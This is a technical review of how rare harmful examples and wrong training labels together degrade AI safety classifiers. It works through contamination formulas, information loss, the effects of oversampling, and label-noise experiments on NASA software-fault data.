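# Rare Positives and Wrong Labels in the Training of AI Safety Classifiers: Does Performance Collapse at a Threshold?

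## Rare positives, wrong labels and what a sharp threshold would look like

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels prompts, responses or other content as harmful or harmless. AI companies use these classifiers, also called guards or guardrail models, to screen chatbot conversations for requests for help with a crime, signs that a user may be suicidal, or attempts to get a model to break its rules. The classifiers learn from examples labelled by people or other models. These examples tend to include too few true cases of harm, which are rare in real traffic and therefore hard to collect, and some wrong labels.

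It is less clear what rare positives and wrong labels do together. As label errors accumulate, performance might hold up and then collapse at a certain error rate, or it might decline gradually. The classifier might also decline gradually while the metric used to evaluate it drops sharply. If the classifier itself collapses at a threshold, developers need to know where that threshold is and keep label errors well below it, whereas if it declines gradually, every corrected label brings some improvement.

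### From labelled examples to a flag

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent design, a classifier built on a language model with 3 billion parameters. Each training example contains an instruction, a yes/no question (such as "Does this content promote violence?"), the content and the recorded answer. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded answer more probable. The procedure doesn't check whether that answer is true, so it trains the model toward a wrong label as strongly as toward a correct one.

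After training, the model reads new content and produces one raw number for "yes", *a*, and one for "no", *b*. A formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The classifier flags whatever scores above a cutoff, which Calvi and colleagues set at 0.5. Operators can move the cutoff without retraining the classifier. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a fast prompt filter, a cutoff of 0.03 blocks more prompts but risks more false alarms, while a cutoff of 0.50 reduces false alarms but may miss some harmful prompts.

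### Rarity in training and rarity in traffic

A positive is an example of what the classifier should catch. The base rate (π) is the true share of positives in a body of data, and class imbalance is a large difference between the number of examples in each class. The imbalance can be extreme in live traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that because events this rare are hard to count, these estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

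The base rate of the training set is a different quantity, and developers largely choose it. Calvi and colleagues ended up with more negatives than positives, so they copied each positive several times with new wording around it. Copying raises the base rate but adds no new cases of harm, and it also repeats any wrong labels among the positives.

Adding negatives can help a classifier even when it makes the training set lopsided. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations) to recognise spam. They used between 1 and 10 spam emails, with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750. For the five best probes, the lopsided set raised the share of spam caught by about 9 percentage points on average, with the cutoff set to flag 1% of ordinary mail.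 With 50 to 150 spam emails, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points. The shortage of positives hurt the probes, and extra negatives partly made up for it. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the test set was half spam, so the experiment doesn't show how well such probes would work in traffic where positives are rare.

"Rare" can mean that a training set has few positives in absolute terms, or that positives make up a small share of the training set or of live traffic. Results from an experiment that changes one of these do not necessarily apply to the others.

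### How labels go wrong

Label noise means errors in the recorded labels, not errors made by the trained classifier. With two classes, it can be described by two rates. The missed-positive rate, *m*, is the share of positive examples that are labeled negative. The false-label rate, *f*, is the share of negative examples that are labeled positive.

Both rates assume that a true label exists, which is something of an idealisation. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The new labels matched the originals for 72% of prompts. The researchers had picked prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier to classify, so the remaining 28% is not an estimate of the error rate across the whole dataset. Some of the apparent errors are also honest disagreements about what counts as harmful. The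 annotators' agreement with one another was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability, so *m* equals *f*. A moderator who presses the wrong key once in fifty items, regardless of content, would produce symmetric noise. Real moderators seldom err so evenly, but many experiments use symmetric noise because it is simple to create by flipping labels at random.

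Class-dependent noise has different rates for the two classes, as can happen when language models label training data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models trained to follow instructions, apply abusive labels too rarely, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 apply them too often. A dataset labelled by Flan-T5 would tend to have a high *m*, while one labelled by GPT-3.5 would tend to have a high *f*.

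With feature-dependent noise, labelling errors are more likely for some kinds of example than for others, even within one class. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Part of the problem was the labelling, since annotators became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. Models trained on the data picked up the same bias. Random errors tend to average out over many examples, but errors that follow a dialect form a pattern that a classifier can learn, and more data of the same kind reinforces it.

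The names vary across the literature. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, call class-dependent noise "asymmetric" and feature-dependent noise "instance-dependent". The difference matters in practice because testing with random flips makes classifiers look more robust than they are. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, generated feature-dependent errors by having imperfect models label images. The resulting labels were somewhat closer to human ones than random flips were, and on two-class tasks they tended to do more damage than random flips at the same overall error rate.

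### Measuring a classifier of rare events

Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out the standard formulas for such a table:

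- Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier gets right: (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8%.
- Recall is the share of positives that it catches: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are really harmful: 80 / 278, or 29%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.42. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a high recall cannot hide a poor precision.

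A classifier that never flags anything would get all 9,900 harmless messages right and score 99% accuracy, higher than the useful classifier, while catching none of the harmful ones. Its accuracy is the share of negatives in the test. Before safety training, Calvi and colleagues' base model flagged nothing and scored 37.8% accuracy on a validation set, which implies that about 62% of that set was positive. On OpenAI's estimate for suicidal ideation, a classifier that never flags it would score 99.95% in live traffic.

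Averaging the accuracy on the two classes is a common but insufficient fix. It gives the classifier in the table 89%, although seven in ten of its alarms are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes this objection about software that looks for early cancer of the oesophagus, where even a modest false-positive rate yields a prohibitive number of false alarms because nearly everyone is healthy. Precision reflects the share of alarms that are false, so it changes with the base rate. If one message in 2,000 were harmful, precision would fall from 29% to about 2% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

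All these figures belong to one cutoff. Two other measures cover every cutoff at once. AUC is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive how they relate. Draw a positive at random and call its score *t*. Let FPR(t) be the share of negatives that score above *t*, let q(t) be the share of all content that does, and let E stand for the average over positives. Then

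AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / q(t)]

The base rate π of the test data appears only in the second formula. If the scores are random, FPR(t) equals q(t), so the ratio is 1 and AUPRC equals π. An AUPRC of 0.4 is therefore worse than chance on balanced data but forty times the chance level when 1% of the data is positive. Dividing by q(t) also gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores, where q(t) is small because the classifier flags few examples. McDermott and colleagues conclude that AUPRC suits only some purposes, and they reject the common advice to prefer it whenever positives are rare.

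Operators usually care about the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is low. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) notes that production guards run at a small false-positive rate so as not to block ordinary users. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate fits that situation. It is the share of positives the classifier catches when the cutoff is set so that it flags, say, 1% of negatives. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At the default cutoff it caught 76.9% of harmful content on average but flagged 15.3% of harmless content. With the same model and training labels, recall fell to 13.8% when the false-positive rate was held to 1%.

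### Three shapes of decline

Plot any of these measures against the share of wrong labels in the training data. The curve may fall in a straight line, with each added point of noise costing about as much as the one before. It may bend, so that early errors cost little and later ones progressively more. Or it may run along a plateau and then collapse within a narrow band of noise levels. Only the plateau with a collapse contains a sharp threshold, meaning a noise level around which performance falls steeply after little change. The recall figures below are invented to show the difference:

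| Wrong labels | Straight decline | Bend | Plateau and collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 70 | 78 | 79 |
| 20% | 60 | 72 | 78 |
| 25% | 55 | 66 | 77 |
| 30% | 50 | 58 | 43 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An experiment that tested only 0% and 40% could not distinguish between the straight line, the bend and the collapse. Adding 20% would distinguish the straight line from the other two, but the bend and the collapse would differ by only 6 points, a gap that might well be due to chance variation between training runs.

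*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* gives a real example of an almost perfectly straight decline. Its LeanGuard classifier, with 395 million parameters, lost 0.81 points of F1 (on a scale of 100) for every 10% of training labels flipped at random, and still scored 80.56 with 30% flipped. The decline must steepen somewhere after 30%, because at 50% symmetric noise the labels carry no information, yet extending the line would give a classifier trained on them an F1 of about 79.

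The same holds for every such curve. Once *m* and *f* add up to 1, harmful and harmless content are equally likely to be labeled positive, so the labels contain no information about which is which. Some noise level will therefore ruin a classifier. The open questions are how narrow the steep part of the curve is and whether it lies within the range of error rates found in real datasets. For real-world datasets in general, Song and colleagues cite error rates from 8.0% to 38.5%.

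A reported "threshold" may not be sharp. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, studied rarity without label noise by removing examples from one class of a genomic dataset. Recall in simpler models such as logistic regression fell from 0.75–0.80 at equal class sizes to nearly zero at 20 negatives per positive. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, declined more slowly and still found a few positives at 100 to 1. The paper places a turning point between ratios of 10 and 20, but the experiment included no ratios in between, so the results can't show whether the drop there was sudden or gradual.

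The theory in the same paper points to a slide. Let *D* stand for how clearly the data separate the classes and η for the number of negatives per positive. The best possible classifier then has

recall = 1 − Φ(−D/2 + ln η / D)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth S-shaped curve. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué derive a "catastrophic" ratio of η = exp(D²/2), past which, they write, the classifier assigns everything to the majority. But entering that ratio in their own formula gives a recall of exactly 50%. With *D* at 1.5, recall passes from 77% at equal sizes through 50% at about 3 to 1 and 22% at 10 to 1, and reaches 11% at 20 to 1. That is a severe loss with no cliff in it.

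The most direct way to test for a sharp threshold is to add noise levels inside the interval where performance dropped and train again. If the drop spreads across the new, smaller intervals, the decline is gradual; if nearly all of it stays inside one of them however finely researchers divide the range, the threshold is sharp. Researchers also need several training runs at each level and should plot them separately, since averaging runs that collapse at slightly different points produces a gentle slope. (The LeanGuard slope comes from a single random seed.) The test labels have to be clean, or their errors will mix with the effects of errors in training. Researchers should also report AUC for the same models when recall drops at one cutoff. If AUC barely changes, the classifier still ranks harmful content above harmless content, and a different cutoff may recover much of the lost recall.

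### When two defects compound

Rarity and label noise compound if the performance loss from both together exceeds the sum of the losses from each alone. Testing for this takes at least four training sets, one for each combination of common or rare positives with clean or noisy labels. Suppose recall is 80% with common positives and clean labels, rarity alone lowers it to 70%, and noise alone lowers it to 75%. If these losses of 10 and 5 points add up, a classifier trained with both defects should reach 65%. A result of 50% would mean that compounding lowered recall by another 15 points.

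Compounding and a sharp threshold are separate claims. Each step of added label noise might reduce recall by 2 points when positives are common and by 6 when they are rare, which would be compounding, but with a straight-line decline in both cases and no threshold. Performance could also collapse at the same noise level whatever the base rate.

If rarity alone has already pushed recall down to 5%, noise can lower it by at most five more points, and the two defects will seem to interact less than they do. The proportion of positives in the test set must also stay the same throughout the comparison, because precision, F1 and AUPRC all shift with it. Gu and colleagues compared clean and noisy labels at several degrees of imbalance and found that noise reduced performance more as the classes grew more unequal. But they changed the balance of the test data along with that of the training data,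 so part of the widening gap could come from the effect of test balance on the measure.

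## How rarity multiplies the effect of label errors

Suppose annotators label 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful. They wrongly mark 1% of the harmless messages as positive (*f* = 1%) and miss 20% of the harmful ones (*m* = 20%). Positive labels therefore go to 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Although 98.8% of all labels are correct, more than half of the 1,790 positive labels are wrong.

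### The share of positive labels that are wrong

Contamination (*c*) is the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative. Wrong positive labels come from the negatives, which make up 1 − π of the data, at the rate *f*. Correct ones come from the positives at the rate 1 − *m*. Dividing the wrong ones by the total gives

c = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + π(1 − m)]

With the same two error rates, 100,000 messages produce very different positive classes depending on the base rate:

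| Base rate (π) | Correct positive labels | Wrong positive labels | Contamination (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 10% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 93% |

The annotators make errors at the same rate in every row. As harm becomes rarer, the number of wrong positive labels hardly changes, while the number of correct ones falls almost to zero.

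Half of the positive labels are wrong when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens at

f = π(1 − m) / (1 − π)

When *m* is 20%, that is a false-label rate of 8.9% at a base rate of 10%, 0.81% at a base rate of 1%, and 0.08% at a base rate of 0.1%. When positives are rare, an error rate that would be excellent in most annotation projects can therefore ruin a classifier.

Contamination rises smoothly through the halfway point, so that point is not a threshold. If *h* is the false-label rate at which half the positive labels are wrong, the formula simplifies to c = f / (f + h). This curve is steepest at zero and flattens from then on. At a 1% base rate, the first 0.1% of false labels contaminates 11% of the positive class, whereas going from 0.7% to 0.9%, which crosses the halfway point, raises contamination only from 46% to 53%. On a logarithmic axis the same curve looks like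 an S with a steep middle, but climbing from 9% to 91% takes a hundredfold increase in *f*. If a classifier does collapse at some noise level, the cause must therefore lie in how it learns or how its performance is measured.

The formula also shows that correcting negatives mislabeled as positive can reduce contamination more than correcting missed positives. In the 1% example, eliminating every missed positive would lower contamination from 55% to just under 50%. Halving the false-label rate would lower it to 38%.

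The relevant base rate is that of the pool when annotators label it. If developers first use a keyword search to collect messages of which 10% are harmful, 10% of the same annotators' positive labels are wrong instead of 55%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because harmless messages that match the keywords are harder to tell from harmful ones, which raises *f*. Balancing the classes after labelling does not change *c*.

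### How much signal survives

A classifier learns from differences between the examples labelled positive and the examples labelled negative, and wrong labels make those groups more alike. Let *d* be the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. In the 1% example it is 200 out of 98,210, or 0.2%. Take any measurable feature, such as the number of violent words in a message, and call its average μ₁ among true positives and μ₀ among true negatives. The group averages are then

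labelled positives: (1 − c)μ₁ + cμ₀

labelled negatives: (1 − d)μ₀ + dμ₁

Subtracting one from the other leaves

gap = (1 − c − d)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If harmful messages contain five violent words on average and harmless ones contain one, the true gap is 4. In the mislabelled data the gap is about 1.8, because the label errors multiply it by 1 − *c* − *d*, which is 0.445. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) derives the same factor for the whole distribution of each class, so it applies to every feature.

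A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance variation. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the information about a gap is proportional to the number of examples times the square of the gap. The 1,790 labelled positives therefore carry roughly as much information as 1,790 × 0.445², or about 350, clean ones. Deleting the 990 wrong labels would leave 800 clean positives, so the wrong labels cancel over half the information in the correct ones.

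That calculation counts only the sampling error among the positives, which dominates when negatives are plentiful. Including the error among the negatives, and comparing with a perfectly labelled set of the same size, gives a simple expression for the share of information that survives:

share kept = (1 − m − f)(1 − c − d)

| Base rate (π) | Labelled negatives that are really positive (d) | Gap factor (1 − c − d) | Information kept |
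|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.82 | 65% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.88 | 69% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.44 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.07 | 6% |

Missed positives do less damage when positives are rare, because they are mixed into a larger negative class. As positives fall from 50% to 10% of the dataset, the data therefore keep slightly more information. Below 10%, false labels (negatives labeled positive) cause the data to lose more information as positives become rarer. With *m* at 20% and no false labels, a dataset with very rare positives would keep about 80% of its information, compared with 67% for a balanced one.

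This gives a reason to expect rarity and label noise to compound, but it is not a forecast of recall. Losing two-thirds of the information hurts a classifier that has barely enough positives far more than one that has plenty. The estimate of 350 also depends on several assumptions:

- Errors strike at random within each class. If they favour certain kinds of message, the gap changes direction as well as size.
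- The classifier relies on differences in averages, as a simple linear model does.
- The spread of each feature is the same in both groups. Mixing the classes actually widens the spread of the labelled positives. If the true gap is one standard deviation, the variance of that feature rises by a quarter, which lowers the estimate further.
- Sampling error is a real constraint, as it is when the model uses many features and has few positives.

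The estimate is too pessimistic for an easy concept. If nearly all harmful messages share a phrase that harmless ones never contain, a flexible model can learn the phrase even when many messages labelled positive are harmless, and treat the labelled positives without the phrase as exceptions.

El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, work out when sampling error matters for a linear classifier trained on two overlapping clouds of points. When examples greatly outnumber features, label noise shrinks every score by the same factor, which is harmless because the scores keep their order. When the numbers of examples and features are comparable, the scores also vary with the random makeup of the training sample. Label noise shrinks the signal but leaves this variation unchanged, so errors increase.

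Their model doesn't show the effect of rarity, however, because they assume that the midpoint between the classes is known in advance. The direction in which the positives lie can then be worked out from the negatives alone. Their shrinkage factor, one minus twice the overall share of flipped labels, would be 0.98 in the 1% example. Developers of a safety classifier don't have such a midpoint. They have to learn what harm looks like from the positive labels, most of which are wrong.

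### What the theory of class-dependent noise guarantees

With more than half the positive labels wrong, it may seem that a classifier would learn the wrong thing altogether. It need not. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, study class-dependent noise. Let η(x) be the probability that a piece of content *x* is truly harmful, and let η̃(x) be the probability that its label is positive. The label is positive if the content is harmful and annotators catch it, or if it is harmless and they mislabel it:

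η̃(x) = (1 − m)η(x) + f(1 − η(x)) = (1 − m − f)η(x) + f

This is a straight line, which in the running example rises from 1% for content that is certainly harmless to 80% for content that is certainly harmful. Content that is more likely to be harmful is always more likely to have a positive label, so a classifier that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would still rank all content in the right order. Blanchard and colleagues prove the equivalent result that the best possible curve of recall against false alarms is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, so the best attainable AUC is also the same.

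What does change is the meaning of the cutoff. A noisy probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of (½ − f)/(1 − m − f), or 62% in the example, so a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 flags less than it should. (A fixed cutoff can fail entirely at noise levels where the ranking is still sound.)

This is also why *m* and *f* must add up to less than 1. At 1 the line is flat, and above 1 it slopes downward, so the classifier learns to rank harmless content as the most harmful. Swapping all the labels would then make them useful again, but developers cannot tell from the data that a swap is needed. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, exchanging the roles of the classes explains the same labels equally well. Developers therefore need other evidence that the annotators do better than chance, such as a small set of carefully checked labels.

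Blanchard and colleagues state the condition in terms of contamination: *c* and *d* must add up to less than 1. The versions are equivalent, because

1 − c − d = π(1 − π)(1 − m − f) / [p(1 − p)]

where *p* is the share of all examples labelled positive. One class can therefore be almost entirely mislabelled as long as the other is nearly clean. At a base rate of 0.1%, *c* is 93% but *d* is only 0.02%, so learning remains possible in principle. Their own motivating case is a detector of nuclear material, where perhaps half of the particles recorded as neutrons are really gamma rays.

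Even when learning from wrong labels is possible in principle, it can take a great deal of data. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a learner who knows *m* and *f* can adjust the training penalty so that, averaged over the random flips, it equals the penalty under true labels. With enough data and a rich enough family of models, the error then approaches the lowest achievable. But the adjustment divides by 1 − *m* − *f*, so as *m* + *f* approaches 1, it magnifies chance fluctuations more, and the paper's bound on the resulting error grows.

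How much extra data this takes is known only within limits. According to van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, *n* noisy labels are worth at most (1 − *m* − *f*)*n* clean ones in their lower bound on error. Their upper bound on error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *m* − *f*), and offsetting that takes the square of this factor in additional data. Together the bounds imply the following range:

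| m + f | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 0.21 (the running example) | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 to 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 to 100 times |
| 0.99 | 100 to 10,000 times |

For symmetric noise, the higher figures are close to correct in the worst case. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, derive nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the error, which scales as 1/(κ√n). Here n is the number of training examples and κ measures how much of the original signal remains in the labels, which is 1 − 2*f* under symmetric noise. Flipping 40% of labels therefore multiplies the data needed for a given error by 25, and flipping 49% multiplies it by 2,500.

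The amount of data needed rises more and more steeply as label errors increase, but it does not jump before the point where the labels carry no information. How performance declines therefore depends on how much data there is. With unlimited data, a classifier would perform well up to that point and then collapse. Zhu and colleagues saw something close to this in a simulation with only two features per example, where accuracy stayed near the best possible until about half the labels were wrong. With a fixed, modest dataset, the classifier would run short of data sooner, so performance should decline well before that point. Most safety classifiers are in this second situation because their positive examples are rare.

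None of these data requirements includes the base rate, which is a serious limitation here. They concern the overall error rate, and at a 1% base rate, a classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of only 1%. A guarantee of coming within one percentage point of the best possible error would therefore allow a classifier to miss every harmful message. If we instead measure the information about the positive class, the running example needs about 2.8 times as much data as a clean set, rather than 1.3 to 1.6 times. At a base rate of 0.1%, it needs 17 times as much.

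The experiments of Natarajan and colleagues contain a likely example of the problem. On a dataset with 300 positives and 700 negatives, one of their methods scored 68.40% accuracy at all three noise settings, from 20% to 40% of labels flipped. A classifier that assigned everything to the larger class would score about 70%, so the method may have stopped finding positives, even though its constant accuracy looks like robustness. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) is more relevant to safety teams because it gives a lower bound for problems in which one kind of mistake is worse than another. In that setting too, label noise cuts the effective number of examples by a factor that no algorithm can avoid.

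### When the error rates are unknown or uneven

Developers seldom know *m* and *f*. Data in which half the messages labeled harmful are actually harmless can look just like correctly labeled data in which many harmful messages resemble harmless ones. To rule this out, Blanchard and colleagues assume that neither true class's distribution is a mixture that includes the other's. A stricter condition that is easier to picture requires some harmful content that could never pass for harmless and some harmless content that could never pass for harmful. They prove that under such conditions a learner can estimate the label error rates from the noisy data and still approach the lowest achievable error.

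Rarity makes the noise rates harder to estimate. The estimate of how much the groups overlap has an error of about √(log n / n) for each labelled group, where n is the number of examples in that group, so the smaller group limits the precision however many negatives there are. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) proves that some error from estimating the noise rates is unavoidable, because very different underlying patterns can produce nearly identical noisy labels. Its lower bound on error includes a separate term for this.

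Feature-dependent noise is worse, since it can make a classifier fail in one region of the input space even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose all 990 false labels in the running example fell on 1,200 harmless messages written in one dialect. The overall false-label rate would still be 1%, but 83% of the messages in that dialect would be labeled positive.

Zhu and colleagues prove this formally. Wherever the most probable noisy label differs from the most probable true label, the labels provide no usable signal, and in the worst case no method trained on them alone can do better than guessing. The share of content where this happens sets a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. That share can be small even when many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated it at no more than 4% in a set of everyday images where 40% of the labels people had assigned were wrong.

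That result is less reassuring for safety classifiers than it sounds, because the images belonged to ten classes. Wrong labels could be spread over nine alternatives, leaving the correct label the most common. With two classes, all the wrong labels for a given class fall on the one alternative, so fewer errors are needed to outnumber the correct labels.

### What rare, mislabelled positives do during training

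Theorems about the best achievable classifier leave out how training gets there, and training has its own difficulties with a small and contaminated class.

Networks fit the large class first because its examples have a larger combined pull on the scores. Under the usual training penalty for two classes, each example pulls its score toward its label (1 or 0) with a force equal to the difference between them. Suppose a network starts by giving every message a score of 0.5. The 98,210 labelled negatives in the running example then pull down with a total force of about 49,100, and the 1,790 labelled positives pull up with 895. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to lower all scores, whatever the messages contain, until the average score matches the share of positive labels, about 1.8%.

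At that point the forces from the two classes balance. Each labelled positive pulls almost 55 times as hard as each labelled negative, so the small class supplies half of the total force and largely determines what the network learns next. But 55% of the pull from the positives comes from wrong labels, so errors too few to notice in the overall error rate now have a major influence on training.

Correct positives have an advantage over mislabelled harmless messages because they resemble one another, so their effects on the model add up, whereas similar messages with correct labels counteract each mislabelled one. A simple model may never fit the errors, but a large network can memorise them one at a time. Zhu and colleagues found that an image network trained from start to finish on noisy labels got steadily worse as noise increased, while a linear classifier placed on top of features learned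 without those labels barely declined. Memorisation may be a greater danger when positives are rare, because the network needs many passes over the data to learn a pattern with few examples, and those passes also let it memorise the errors.

A model that fits its training data perfectly can have trouble recognising a rare class even when every label is correct. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analyse linear models with so many parameters that they fit every training example. The weights of such a model reflect the accidental quirks of all the examples. When one class is much larger, the quirks of its examples outweigh what the model has learned about the small class. False labels would presumably make this worse, since the model must also fit hundreds of harmless messages as harmful, but Mor and Carmon did not study them.

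Developers usually correct for imbalance by giving the positives more weight, often by oversampling (repeating them in the training set). To balance the classes in the running example, they would repeat each labelled positive about 55 times. The 990 wrong labels would become about 54,000 wrong entries, and the share of wrong labels in the whole training set would rise from 1.2% to 28%. Contamination would stay at 55% and the positive class would still be worth about 350 clean examples, but the network would train on each of these errors 55 times per pass instead of once, making them easier to memorise.

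There is still an argument for balancing the classes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a result by Menon and co-authors on balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes. Among measures built from those two rates, it is the only one for which the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean labels, whatever the noise rates and the base rate. Training on a balanced set roughly minimizes balanced error, so with ample data 0.5 remains the right cutoff for that measure.

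However, harmless messages now score closer to the cutoff. With clean labels, an obviously harmless message should score close to 0 after balancing. In the running example it would score 0.36, because balancing counts labels that wrongly mark similar messages as harmful 55 times each. At a base rate of 0.1% it would score 0.48. That is still below the cutoff, but a small random error in the learned score is enough to cause a false alarm, and almost all traffic is made up of these messages.

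Oversampling may also do less than developers expect. Mor and Carmon note that reweighting or resampling has little effect on models that fit all their training data, because multiplying a penalty of nearly zero by 55 still gives nearly zero. In their analysis, adjusting the scores after training works better, which for two classes amounts to moving the cutoff.

More elaborate methods create new positives instead of copying old ones. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (*Restoring balance*, 2024) calculate how resampling affects linear classifiers and find that combining oversampling of the small class with undersampling of the large one works best. They also train a generative model on the small class to produce more examples. Their theory assumes correct labels. In the running example, a generator that faithfully imitated the labelled positives would produce harmless messages more than half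 the time and label them all harmful. Undersampling does not multiply the errors, because it only discards labelled negatives, but it leaves the mislabelled positives in the training set.

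## The evidence for compounding: experiments that corrupt the labels of rare classes

Label errors should do more damage as positives become rarer, according to the arithmetic of contamination. Researchers have tested the combination of wrong labels and rare positives since the 2000s, mostly on data unrelated to AI safety, such as records of faulty software, gene measurements and insurance claims. They usually take a dataset whose labels they trust, deliberately change some labels, train classifiers on the corrupted data and test the classifiers against correct labels.

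### Two meanings of "5% noise"

An experimenter can add 5% noise by giving every label a 5% chance of flipping. In a dataset of 100,000 messages with 1,000 positives, this mislabels about 50 positives and 4,950 negatives, so 84% of the messages labelled positive are really negative. Alternatively, the experimenter can flip only 50 labels, which is 5% of the number of positives. Even if all 50 flipped labels belong to negatives, fewer than 5% of the messages labelled positive are really negative.

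Papers use "noise level" for both an error rate, like the 5% chance, and an error count, like the 50 flips. In this example, one produces a hundred times as many errors as the other.

The choice also determines whether an experiment can detect the compounding that the arithmetic predicts. Contamination rises as positives get rarer if the error rate is fixed, but stays constant if the number of errors is proportional to the number of positives. For example, if an experimenter relabels 10% of the positives as negative and an equal number of negatives as positive, one in ten positive labels is wrong whether positives make up half the data or a thousandth of it. Such an experiment can measure how much harm a given level of contamination does, but it can't detect compounding because it prevents rarity from raising contamination.

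Annotators who label a random sample of traffic make mistakes message by message, so their errors behave more like a rate, whereas most of the older experiments used a count of wrong labels.

### Faulty software modules

*Identifying Learners Robust to Low Quality Data* (Folleco, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues, 2009) used seven datasets from NASA software projects, including flight-control software for a satellite. Each record describes one program module by 13 measurements, with a label for whether the module is prone to faults. The fault-prone modules are the positives and make up between 6% and 20% of each dataset. The researchers trained more than 5.5 million models, using eleven types of classifier.

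They set the number of flipped labels with a formula:

flipped labels = 2 × L × P

Here *P* is the number of positives and *L* is the noise level, which ran from 10% to 50%. They also varied the share of flips that fell on positives, from none to all. In their example, a dataset has 1,000 modules, 100 of them positive, and *L* is 30%, so 60 labels flip. If 75% of the flips fall on positives, 45 positives become negatives and 15 negatives become positives. The training set then has 70 positive labels, 15 of which (21%) are wrong.

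The results below are averages over all seven datasets and all ways of dividing the errors between the classes. A support vector machine separates the classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and naive Bayes combines the measurements as if they were independent. The third column uses the average base rate of the pooled data, 12.6%.

| Noise level (L) | Flips as a share of positives | Flips as a share of all labels | Random forest AUC | Random forest F1 | Support vector machine F1 | Naive Bayes F1 |
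|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.994 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 40% | 5.0% | 0.991 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 60% | 7.6% | 0.985 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 80% | 10.1% | 0.970 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 100% | 12.6% | 0.951 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Random forest's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.59, even though on average no more than about one label in eight was wrong. Its AUC fell only from 0.994 to 0.951. Folleco and colleagues left the cutoff at 0.5, which affects F1 but not AUC. The choice of measure also changed which classifier looked best. RIPPER, a rule-learning method, had the highest average F1 of the eleven classifiers but one of the three lowest average AUCs.

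Folleco and colleagues also corrupted between one and seven of the measurements in both the training and test data, and every row of the table pairs a level of label noise with the same level of measurement noise. Corrupting seven measurements instead of one lowered random forest's average F1 from 0.77 to 0.70, so part of the decline in the table comes from measurement noise, though probably the smaller part. In the statistical analysis, the level of label noise did far more to separate robust classifiers from fragile ones than the level of measurement noise did.

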